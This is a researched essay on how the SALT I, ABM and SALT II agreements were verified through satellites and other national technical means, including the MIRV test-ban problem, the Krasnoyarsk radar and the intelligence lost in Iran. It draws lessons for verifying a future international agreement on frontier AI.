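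Film was also slow. An NRO satellite typically returned about one capsule a week during a mission, and in the early years the film could take several more days to reach analysts in Washington. This delay hardly mattered for silos, because they took far longer to build. It would have mattered more for a weapon that a state could move or assemble in a few days.

Spies played a smaller part. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, an October 1971 speech to the National War College, CIA director Richard Helms said that recruiting agents depended too much on luck for the president to rely on them. But Helms thought Soviet leaders would be more cautious because they could never be sure that an agent would not report their cheating.

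### Rules that protected the satellites

From 1946 to 1970, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in arms control talks, and the Soviet Union usually called inspection an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) traces how the United States came to drop this demand. By 1965 some American arms controllers believed they could check limits on launchers without entering Soviet territory. By mid-1968 the government was privately prepared to do without inspectors, but it kept asking for them until Moscow firmly refused in 1970.

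The agreements replaced inspection with three rules. Article XII of the ABM Treaty required each side to use its own national technical means, "not to interfere with" those of the other, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats all three.

The rule against interference protected the satellites themselves, and the Department of State gave interfering with one in orbit as an example of a violation. This was a considerable change for the Soviet Union, whose spokesmen had called intelligence satellites unlawful as late as 1960. By 1970 it had a large programme of its own, and according to Helms it launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites that year as the United States. Each side therefore had something to lose if the other started attacking satellites.

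The rule protected only methods consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law", which left a loophole. Soviet negotiators had indicated informally that they considered flights by American U-2 spy planes to be espionage. But neither side defined the line between verification and espionage, and Perry writes that the American delegation "did not inquire too closely".

In early 1972 the United States planned to put on record that current practices could continue, and the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent. In February the delegation changed its mind and threatened to reply that Article XII was adequate by itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the secretary of defense still wanted a statement, while the CIA, the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred no formal statement. The two governments left the ambiguity in place,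 and the statements published with the treaty don't address the subject.

The rule on concealment explicitly exempted each side's existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so, but neither side could put up a new cover to block the satellites' view. On May 20, 1972, the American delegation stressed that Article V also applied to places where submarines were fitted out or berthed. The exemption spared both countries from redesigning their factories but also gave them an argument in later disputes over concealment.

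Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with doubts about compliance, and the Commission also served the Interim Agreement. One side could raise a question based on what its satellites had seen, and the other could answer with information. The Commission could also discuss interference, concealment, amendments and procedures for dismantling old weapons. It had no inspectors, and each side provided information voluntarily. Helms expected the Commission to be a good test of whether the two governments could maintain a stable arrangement.

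But a government could not raise a question without revealing something about what it knew. A Soviet ABM radar near Moscow once illuminated an American signals satellite, which could have counted as interference. The State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO did not want Moscow to learn that the satellite had collected data from the radar.

### How the limits matched what satellites could see

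American officials studied what they could monitor before they decided what to propose. In July 1969 Nixon's National Security Council created a Verification Panel to judge whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance. The panel had met nearly fifty times by October 1972, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the SALT documents. Helms, who sat on the panel, explained that officials took each weapon separately and worked out which limits the United States could check by itself. They then combined those limits into possible agreements.

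Helms told the War College that satellites could count silos, launch pads and aircraft. They could not see how many warheads a missile carried, or measure precisely how accurate or powerful those warheads were. This is one reason the Interim Agreement counted launchers. Silos stay in place, but a state can keep spare missiles in a warehouse, so a count of silos does not show how many missiles it owns.

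Silo size was a rough substitute for missile size. The parties agreed not to increase the dimensions of silos "significantly", which they defined as more than 10 to 15%. But they did not specify whether a silo could grow by that much in both width and depth, which would increase its volume by up to about 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). They also failed to agree on what counted as a heavy missile, so the United States issued its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union.

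Mobile ICBMs were harder to monitor. Helms estimated that the United States could take a year or so to detect a forbidden mobile missile programme, and could then judge the number of missiles only roughly. He argued that a total ban would be easier to check than a numerical limit, for the reason Harold Brown later called a "double bind". The American delegation proposed a ban, but the Soviet Union refused. On May 20, 1972, the Americans withdrew the proposal and declared that deploying mobile ICBMs would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

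The most important omission was multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that travel on one missile but can strike separate targets. A force of 1,000 missiles with three warheads each can deliver 3,000 warheads without any new launchers. Similarly, an AI deal could cap the number of large data centres but leave their owners free to train ever more capable models in them.

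In 1969 US officials considered banning MIRV tests. During such a test, a missile releases several objects in space, so they looked for a way to prohibit these releases. But American reconnaissance satellites also released capsules in space to return film to Earth. CORONA and GAMBIT each had two capsules, and HEXAGON would have five. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969), the panel studying MIRVs could not find a definition that would ban the tests and still permit the satellites.

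The National Reconnaissance Office's *Impact of Collateral MIRV Test Bans on Satellite Intelligence Collection Systems* (1969), a memo by Colonel Lew Allen, went through the possible ways to tell them apart:

- **Timing.** The satellites usually returned one capsule a week, but they could release them much closer together.
- **Air resistance.** Film capsules slow down high in the atmosphere, and warheads usually do not. But engineers could test a MIRV system with objects that slowed down like capsules.
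- **Weight.** Capsules weighed from about 250 to 800 pounds, and a MIRV test could use almost any weight.
- **Propulsion.** Capsules carried small rockets to bring them down, and a MIRV system might also put a rocket on each warhead.
- **Radio signals.** Capsules transmitted data about their condition, but the data gave no indication of their purpose.

Allen added that even detailed knowledge of one of these objects would reveal very little about the system that released it. He concluded that none of the differences would support "a precise definition of a ban which would be verifiable". A strict rule would have banned the satellites needed to verify the rest of the agreement, while a loose one would have let a state disguise a MIRV test as a reconnaissance mission.

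Better sensors might have made a MIRV ban possible, but both governments would still have had to want one. The United States was already developing MIRVs for its own missiles, and Kissinger warned Nixon in May 1969 that a ban could weaken the American ability to retaliate. Another NRO officer, Captain John Meceda, feared that a test ban would stop only the United States, because Congress would never fund secret tests.

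### Doubts inside the American system

In April 1969, seven months before the SALT talks began, Nixon tentatively agreed to cancel the HEXAGON reconnaissance satellite. The Bureau of the Budget argued that the extra intelligence did not justify the cost. *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance* (Perry, 1973) calls HEXAGON the costliest and longest development in the first ten years of the national reconnaissance programme. The Defense Department and the CIA supported HEXAGON, and the CIA emphasised its value for policing arms control.

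Helms and the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, appealed against the decision. According to Day's *The hour of the wolf*, their main argument seems to have been that HEXAGON was essential for monitoring treaties. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory, which competed with it for funding, would have taken sharper pictures, but of such small areas that it could easily have missed a weapon a few kilometres away. In papers prepared for the appeal, the CIA pointed out that the American SALT proposals assumed HEXAGON's search photographs would be available. Nixon reversed the decision and cancelled the laboratory instead, and HEXAGON survived a second attempt to cut it that November.

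The episode shows how close the United States came to negotiating without HEXAGON, the satellite its own proposals depended on. It is weaker evidence that a treaty would have been impossible without HEXAGON, because the people who said so also wanted to save an expensive programme. CORONA was also already finding most new silos, and planners thought that six CORONA and five GAMBIT launches a year could match existing coverage.

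The NRO also tried to work out how many more satellites it would need. Allen (1969), in *Additive NRP Costs Associated with Monitoring SALT Option III, IV or V*, estimated the annual cost of monitoring several possible agreements, averaged over five years. In the worst case, the main increases were:

| Satellite | Launches planned per year | Launches needed per year | Extra annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
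| HEXAGON | 4 | 6 | $96 million |
| GAMBIT | 4 | 6 | $48 million |
| Small signals satellites | 2 | 6 | $28 million |

With supporting costs, the total was about $190 million a year. In the average case, the only extra cost was $8 million for one more signals satellite. The estimate left out backup satellites to keep the cost down. An earlier version had included them because every launch had to succeed.

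Two tasks accounted for all the extra photographic launches in the worst case. Officials wanted GAMBIT to photograph naval weapons every two months, which required six launches a year. They also wanted HEXAGON to cover built-up areas twice every six months in case the Soviet Union hid mobile ABM launchers there. Allen thought six HEXAGON launches would be enough if the two passes could come at any time in the six months. If they had to be three months apart, the NRO would need eight. The existing schedule could probably handle everything else, so most of the cost came from a few hard-to-see targets.

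The NRO did not increase its launches. It launched three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973, two a year in 1974 and 1975, and one a year after that. GAMBIT launches fell from four in 1972 to two a year by the middle of the decade. The Space Review takes this as a sign that the satellites had improved enough to need fewer launches. That is plausible, but the NRO's budget was also flat in the first half of the 1970s. And a computer study in April 1972 had found that monitoring the treaties without extra launches might reduce coverage of other targets in some circumstances.

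NRO officers worried that negotiators expected too much of their satellites. In January 1971 one wrote that the agency's representative on the verification group, Major Harold Coyle, needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". The next month Coyle reported that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO about what its satellites could verify. The NRO asked for a formal role as a consultant so it could correct them.

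Some of these worries concerned weapons that the ABM Treaty did cover. The treaty prohibited both sides from turning anti-aircraft missiles into ABMs, and some Americans suspected that the Soviet SA-5 could be converted. CIA analysts thought the idea made little sense, and in 1970 a Soviet official told the Americans that almost every component would have to be replaced. But a new interceptor disguised as an anti-aircraft missile would be hard to identify. In August 1972 Allen, by then a general, warned that photographs would probably not be enough, and that the Soviet Union could test such a missile without telemetry.

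The treaty dealt with this problem by prohibiting tests of other weapons "in an ABM mode". The United States gave examples of what it would count as a violation, such as firing an anti-aircraft missile at a target that flew like a ballistic missile. This gave monitors a visible event to look for. But Allen pointed out that the statement also committed the United States to finding such tests, and he asked for a satellite that could detect them.

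Secrecy was another problem, because Congress and the public would have to trust satellites whose existence the government did not officially admit. In May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed an open satellite built only to verify an arms agreement. It would let the United States accuse the Soviet Union of a violation without revealing American spy satellites, even if one of them had discovered the violation first. The two countries could run the satellite together, or each could operate its own.

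Naka (1969), in *Background Material for ExCom Meeting of August 7*, circulated an NRO paper that described advantages of this idea. The paper predicted that the Soviet Union would propose a resolution of two to ten metres, so even the sharpest images would have been only about as good as CORONA's. A second paper argued against admitting that the spy satellites existed. It warned that disclosure would be irreversible, would encourage the Soviet Union to hide its sensitive sites, and might lead neutral countries to forbid the satellites from passing overhead. It acknowledged that disclosure might win some support in Congress for an agreement.

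The committee preparing for the talks sent NASA's proposal to another committee for later study, and the government never adopted it. Both countries relied on their secret satellites instead. The phrase "national technical means" let them protect the satellites by treaty without acknowledging them, but it gave the American public no way to judge how well the satellites worked.

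## What the treaty record supports

The 1972 agreements can serve as a precedent only if satellites caught the violations that mattered, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In the 1970s the United States complained about eight Soviet activities that seemed to break or stretch the rules, and in 1983 it found a huge radar in a prohibited location. But these successes are weaker evidence for partial verification than they appear, because the two governments had chosen limits they could already check.

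### The disputes of the 1970s

Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, testified to senators about the eight complaints in September 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) prints the testimony alongside a State Department account of how each one ended. These were the main cases:

| What the United States saw | Why it was in doubt | How it ended |
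|---|---|---|
| New silos of an unfamiliar design at ICBM fields (1973) | They might have held missiles | Moscow said they were launch-control centres, and Washington eventually agreed |
| A radar for the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, apparently tracking ballistic missiles (1973–74) | This might have been a forbidden test "in an ABM mode" | Moscow denied it, but the activity stopped soon after the complaint |
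| A substantial increase in concealment (1974) | It might have impeded verification later | By early 1975 the practice no longer seemed to be expanding |
| The SS-19, a new ICBM much larger than the one it replaced (1975) | The two sides had never agreed what counted as a heavy missile | Washington accepted that it was not a violation, and SALT II defined the term |
| Delays in dismantling old launchers (1976) | None: Moscow admitted that 41 were late | The Soviets finished the work by June 1, 1976 |
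| A large net over a silo at a test range (1977) | It might have hidden a change in the silo's size | Moscow said the rule did not apply, but removed the net |

The other two complaints concerned a radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula and an inaccurate Soviet report about dismantled test launchers. The State Department considered neither strategically significant.

American monitors easily found the new silos in 1973, but had difficulty telling whether they were missile launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) put their number at about 150 and described features they shared with missile silos, including doors designed to blow away. If they had been launchers, they would have added about 9% to the Soviet total. Washington did not close the matter until early 1977, after two years of talks and further intelligence. An inspector who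 looked inside could probably have settled it in a day. The Heritage Foundation, though critical of the agreements, thought it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles in a programme too large to hide.

The SA-5 radar might have been taking precise measurements of missile tests, which the treaty allowed, but American analysts could not rule out that this was a first step towards a missile defence. A working defence would have required much more testing and visible changes to other parts of the SA-5 system, and the analysts saw no such changes. Their confidence therefore came partly from expecting to detect a later stage of development.

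The Soviet Union also complained about the shelters that the United States put over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet, but from 1973 the United States used prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, while the Soviet Union said they blocked its satellites' view. The United States almost halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate Soviet complaint. The case shows that a state can impede verification without meaning to cheat, and that it can sometimes fix the problem easily.

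Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, later argued that the Carter administration had resolved its concerns by accepting violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Perle was criticizing how Washington responded, and he assumed it had seen the activities. But governments can only complain about what they notice, so the complaints don't show what the satellites missed.

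### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars because it stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. An American satellite first detected it in July 1983.

By then the Soviets had built much of it. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American report that uses another name for the site, describes images in which antenna modules already covered about three quarters of the transmitter's face. Cloud hid the receiver building in the first image, and when analysts later saw it, about 90% of its frame was complete. They expected the receiver to be 86 metres high.

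To estimate the radar's age, the analysts compared it with similar radars whose construction they had followed from an earlier stage. They concluded that work had been under way for two to two and a half years. Some of their comparisons used the radar's condition in January 1984, six months after its discovery, so the delay before discovery may have been closer to Dewey's figure of 18 months. Dewey blamed the failure to look there, and the Los Angeles Times reported that cloud and the long Arctic night also delayed the discovery.

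The delay did not matter much, because the radar was slow to build. The analysts thought its exterior could be complete by 1986, which gave Washington about three years' notice. A nationwide missile defence would also have needed interceptors and other radars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, radars take longer to build than any other part of such a network, so a new one could be the first sign of an illegal defence. The United States had therefore found the radar in time by the standard of effective verification.

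American officials disagreed about the purpose of the Siberian radar. Some thought it was a future "battle manager" that could direct interceptors. The photo analysts judged it was for early warning, because its antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while the radars that managed Moscow's missile defences tilted at 25. The CIA told Congress that the radar was "potentially quite vulnerable" (Gordon, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*), and some analysts doubted its value for missile defence.

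The treaty banned an early-warning radar in that position whether or not it could manage a battle. The rule depended on the radar's location and direction, which a photograph could show. For years Moscow claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, which was its only real defence. But on December 24, 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note, since published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

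In April 1987 a Swedish company released a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to support the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). That September the Soviets let a group of US congressmen tour the site. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the State Department welcomed the visit but called such tours "no substitute for effective verification".

Moscow stopped building the radar in October 1987. The following summer it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, but still denied any violation (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quotes him saying the leadership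 had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". Satellites gave Washington good evidence of a violation but could not make Moscow stop. Construction continued for more than four years after the satellites found the radar, and Moscow took more than six years to admit the violation.

### Limits chosen because satellites could check them

The Krasnoyarsk case and the disputes of the 1970s involved limits that American officials had chosen with satellite monitoring in mind. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that in about 1966 the United States shifted from trying to limit missiles to trying to limit launchers, because launchers were easier to monitor. He said improvements in monitoring "actually made SALT I and II possible".

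This creates a selection problem. Suppose two states consider ten limits, conclude that they can monitor four, and sign only those. If monitoring then works in all four cases, the success rate is 100%, but that rate excludes the six limits they rejected, and an AI deal might need one of those.

The limits that are easiest to check may be less useful. In *Breakout*, a 1970s draft RAND study for the US arms control agency, Harris warned that negotiators were tempted to choose limits that were "verifiable, even though less important" for strategic stability. Harris thought the agreements protected monitoring of a declining share of what mattered.

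The United States also had years to learn what to look for. According to a study released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agreements came nearly a decade after the two sides had developed the weapons covered, and officials judged verification largely by their experience in the late 1960s. Monitors of frontier AI would have less time to learn because the technology changes much faster.

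States sometimes accept limits they cannot check. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. The selection problem is therefore worst for agreements in which a secret violation could threaten a state's security, because governments have the most reason to insist on verification there. An agreement on frontier AI would probably be one of them.

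### Competition in what the agreements left out

After 1972 both sides put multiple warheads on more of their missiles, which the Interim Agreement allowed. The Soviets also increased their striking power by replacing the SS-11 with the larger SS-19. By the Heritage Foundation's figures, the SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, 45% more than the SS-11's 69. American intelligence found no sign that the Soviets had enlarged their silos by more than the agreement allowed. The monitoring worked, but the limit on silo size did not prevent the Soviets from fitting much larger missiles into silos that complied with it.

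Spare missiles offered another route. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites a congressional panel's 1978 warning that crews could reuse the silos of two new Soviet missiles, the SS-17 and SS-18. Compressed air pushed these missiles out of the silo, and testimony suggested that crews could load another within hours.

The SS-20 was a mobile missile with a range too short for the Interim Agreement to cover. But it used the first two stages of an intercontinental missile, and American analysts believed the Soviets had tested it with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. If they replaced the ballast with fuel, the SS-20 could reach intercontinental range. A commercial data centre poses a similar problem, because its owner could switch it to a prohibited training run.

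The limits still had some value, because without a freeze Moscow could have built more silos as well as larger missiles. But the 1972 precedent shows only that outsiders could check the limits, not that they restrained the competition enough. Based on the SALT I record, the Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any advantage that SALT II's provisions or ambiguities allowed.

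### Room for error

The United States could also tolerate some undetected violations. If the 150 disputed silos had held missiles, the Soviet Union would have had a larger force, but the United States could still have retaliated with its submarine missiles. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US arms control agency, said after Krasnoyarsk that "our security has not yet suffered because of Soviet noncompliance".

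Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that people who doubted the American deterrent would want closer monitoring of every provision.

The treaties of the 1970s therefore tested partial verification only between states that could each survive a fair amount of cheating. Some people expect AI to be different, because one hidden project could decide the outcome.

### The wider nuclear record

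Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed other nuclear agreements: promises by states not to acquire nuclear weapons, US agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia to limit them, and bans on nuclear tests. For each type, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. These systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and had detected all of them.

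This is encouraging for verification, but only one of those systems works mainly from a distance. The International Monitoring System for nuclear tests has about 300 stations that monitor for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But a nuclear explosion sends a signal through the ground that a state cannot easily suppress, and a training run produces no comparable signal. The system also depends on cooperation, because many countries host its stations.

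The strongest system for limiting US and Soviet or Russian weapons combined national technical means with declarations and on-site inspections. Baker counts one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties that used this system. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, 26 years after the INF Treaty entered into force. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in that case, and credits mainly national technical means. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so finding a secret one always depended on intelligence.

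The agreements that relied only on national technical means are harder to judge. Baker notes that neither side is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation, building a force far above the limits, so nobody has tested the system against a determined attempt.

Baker also acknowledges that the public would not know about a well-kept secret. But states often want rivals to know that they have nuclear weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal old programmes, so there are probably few such secrets. This reasoning is less reassuring for AI, because a state could benefit from a powerful system without announcing it.

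### Iraq before 1991

The clearest failure came under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Iraq was a member, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material at its declared sites. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of those sites and came close to making a bomb. The IAEA discovered the programme only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

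The inspectors had very limited means of investigating undeclared sites. Baker reports several of experts' explanations for this gap, usually given with little evidence. Negotiators thought that more intrusive inspections were politically unacceptable, and that most states would find it too difficult to produce their own nuclear material. They also assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them, but the agencies did not do so in Iraq.

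Iraq is therefore a warning about inspecting only declared sites and about relying on intelligence to cover the rest. Washington would probably watch China's AI industry much more closely than anyone watched Iraq in the 1980s, which defenders of a deal without inspectors can cite in its favour. But a covert cluster could be hidden inside buildings, as Iraq's programme was.

Iran, Libya and Syria, like Iraq, built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA failed to notice under the same system. By contrast, Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from an inspected facility.

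After 1991, governments negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors investigate suspicious places outside a country's declared nuclear sites. Baker considers tips from intelligence agencies irreplaceable for deciding where to look. Inspectors then take samples, and in Iran they found traces of processed uranium at three suspected sites. Baker considers the protocols nearly untested against secret weapons programmes, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued one while applying them.

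Baker's conclusions about AI are cautiously optimistic, but they depend on inspectors being able to check mechanisms built into chips. There is some historical support for starting with weaker verification, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker recommends beginning with an incomplete system that governments can quickly strengthen. On this view, outside observation might be a reasonable start for an AI deal even if it could not support the deal for long.

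### Scoring treaties by their verification rules

In April 2026 researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament tried to compare agreements more systematically. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 of them from 0 to 100 on six variables:

- **Mechanisms:** how many ways the agreement provides to check compliance.
- **Access:** how deeply inspectors can look into a state's activities.
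- **Triggers:** whether inspections happen automatically or the inspected state can delay or refuse them.
- **Phases:** how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.
- **Independence:** whether a third party or the parties themselves carry out the checks.
- **National technical means:** what the agreement provides for states' own monitoring systems.

The researchers gave mechanisms and access a weight of 2 each, triggers and phases 1.5 each, and lower weights to the other two. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher than agreements on low-risk ones.

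There were many exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, although it covers extremely dangerous weapons, while the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand rigorous checks because they had similar incentives and capabilities, while agreements among many countries tended to be weaker. The US-Soviet record is mildly encouraging for a deal between the United States and China. For AI, though, the researchers expect reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

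The score measures how much verification an agreement provides on paper, not how well it detects cheating. Inspections earn points for access and independence, but Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors. The ABM Treaty provided for no inspections, yet satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar. National technical means carry little weight, so an agreement that relies on them will score poorly even if satellites can see everything it limits. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the researchers' online tool lets users change them.

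To find out whether higher scores lead to better detection, researchers would have to compare the scores with the violations each system caught or missed. Few cases are known, and the data would not include any cheating that remains secret.

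## The Senate and adequacy from SALT I to SALT II

In 1972 Richard Nixon asked Congress to accept limits on Soviet missiles that the United States would check without inspectors, and Congress agreed in about four months. Jimmy Carter made a similar request for SALT II in 1979, but the Senate argued over the treaty for the rest of the year and never voted on it.

Congress approved the two agreements of 1972 in different ways. The ABM Treaty, like any treaty, needed the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators could have blocked it if all 100 had voted. The Interim Agreement, which the State Department described as "limited in scope and time", was not a treaty. Nixon submitted it to both the Senate and the House for approval by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each.

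### 1972: an argument about numbers

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee unanimously approved both SALT I agreements on July 21, 1972. On August 3, the full Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 (Lang 2017, *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*). The two opponents, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, thought it immoral to give up a means of defending Americans against nuclear attack. Better monitoring would not have changed their minds, because they objected to the treaty's purpose.

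The Interim Agreement caused more trouble because it let the Soviet Union have more missile launchers than the United States. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American SALT delegation, attacked it before the Senate Armed Services Committee on July 25. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (Van Cleave, 1972), the record of that testimony, he pointed out that each side had had about 1,040 ICBM launchers when the talks began in 1969. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more than 1,600, along with a large advantage in throw weight, the total payload its missiles could carry. Van Cleave suggested that future Soviet historians might call this "the golden age of Soviet negotiation".

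He did not expect the Senate to reject the agreements, and advised senators who supported them to vote "Yes, but", the "but" being money for new weapons. The defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had similarly considered the agreements acceptable only if Congress funded a strong research programme, the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine.

Only two senators attended the start of that hearing. The chairman soon left to manage a bill on the Senate floor, and Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, took over the questioning. Jackson proposed amending the joint resolution to state that a future treaty should not leave the United States with lower levels of intercontinental weapons than the Soviet Union. On August 14 he told the Senate that over the long run there was "no substitute for equal numbers of launchers", after allowing for differences in throw weight (quoted on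 the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

The administration had argued that American bombers, overseas bases, multiple warheads and better technology made up for the lower numbers. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson replied, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). The administration accepted the principle of numerical equality after Jackson dropped a separate proposal threatening to end the agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a huge build-up. On September 14 the Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*).

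The House had already approved the Interim Agreement by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. The House accepted the Senate's amended version by 308 to 4 on September 25, and Nixon signed the resolution five days later.

Verification played a small part in the Senate debate. When Senators Gale McGee and Edmund Muskie explained their support for the ABM Treaty on August 3, 1972, neither mentioned verification. McGee wanted the United States to keep bargaining from strength. Muskie complained in the Congressional Record (1972) that the Senate had just taken up a bill to continue the build-up of offensive weapons, and that past agreements had often accelerated the arms race in areas they did not cover.

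Administration officials mentioned verification mainly to explain what had been left out of SALT I. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a White House document for answering critics, explained that the United States had tried to limit the testing and deployment of MIRVs, which it considered the easiest activities to verify. The Soviet Union had wanted to limit production and deployment instead, but would not accept the inspectors needed to check production.

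Congress was also poorly equipped to question the monitoring. It had no committee to oversee intelligence, and the agencies did not give it their information on Soviet compliance with SALT I. Even the Air Force Office of Special Projects, which planned the satellites, complained in *SALT Verification* (1972), a memo written 25 days after the ABM vote, that it had received "very little guidance" on how the agreement's verification needs should affect its plans. The large majorities of 1972 are therefore weak evidence that senators had examined the remaining doubt and found it acceptable.

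In June 1972, Henry Kissinger tried to reassure members of Congress by arguing, in effect, that the political penalty for cheating would be high. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), he told them that any country that broke or circumvented the agreement would endanger "a broad political relationship" as well as a limited arms deal. The Heritage Foundation replied that Moscow could see how much American presidents wanted arms control, and would expect them to excuse violations they could call minor. Carter nevertheless used Kissinger's argument again in April 1979.

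### What the United States lost in Iran

Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The treaty gave both sides the same ceiling on launchers and bombers, as Jackson had demanded. It also allowed each side to introduce only one new type of ICBM, so negotiators had to define "new". According to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979), they decided that changing a key characteristic of an existing ICBM by more than 5% would make it a new missile.

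A photograph of a closed silo could not show whether the missile inside was 6% larger than before, so analysts needed measurements from flight tests. Some of the best measurements came from two CIA listening posts in northern Iran, close to the Soviet border. Together with satellites, the posts monitored most Soviet missile tests, and Time reported that the data revealed a missile's length, diameter and launch weight. The United States lost both posts after the Iranian revolution in early 1979.

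The posts in Iran mattered because they were located where they could pick up signals soon after a missile's launch. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that Turkey could not replace Iran because the Caucasus Mountains blocked signals from the crucial early part of a flight. Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979) reported that Graham called the claim that the United States could duplicate the Iranian posts "fraudulent". The United States had lost another advantage when William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, sold the Soviets the technical manual for the KH-11, an advanced photographic satellite, for $3,000.

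In April 1979 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, briefed senators in secret. According to The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, press reports soon said he had told them it would take five years to make up for the loss of the posts. *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* reported that White House aides were angry at Turner for giving the senators an estimate and for refusing to say publicly whether the treaty could be verified.

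Harold Brown, the defence secretary, answered on April 17 in a statement printed in the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He estimated that the United States would need until 1983 or 1984 to recover everything it had lost in Iran, but that in about a year it could regain enough to verify SALT II adequately. The 1983 or 1984 estimate was close to Turner's reported figure, so the two men largely agreed about the damage but disagreed about how much of the lost information was needed to verify the treaty.

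Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of the Mershon Center took Brown's side, on the grounds that monitors needed to know only what the treaty limited. They listed other ways to follow a Soviet test:

- **Radars that see over the horizon** bounce signals off the upper atmosphere. They could measure a missile's speed or recognise its type from the way its exhaust disturbed the air.
- **Early-warning satellites** could detect the heat of a launch.
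- **Ships near the target area** could track the warheads as they came down and help analysts estimate their weight.
- **Listening satellites** could intercept telemetry. Data on fuel flow, for example, helped analysts work out a missile's range, launch weight and throw weight.

Brown's main argument was that the United States would have many chances to observe a new or modified Soviet ICBM, which would need about 20 test flights over several years. American systems might miss some flights and lose data from others, but analysts would judge compliance from the whole series. The one-year gap also mattered less if a test programme lasted several years.

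A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose the remaining systems have an even chance of collecting useful data from each flight, independently of other flights. Out of 20 flights, they would collect data from ten on average, and the chance of getting at least five is more than 99%. But a mountain range blocks signals from the same part of every flight from a test site. If the early part is out of sight, 20 flights give no more information about it than one. The strength of Brown's argument therefore depended on whether the other systems could measure the same characteristics as the Iranian posts to within 5%.

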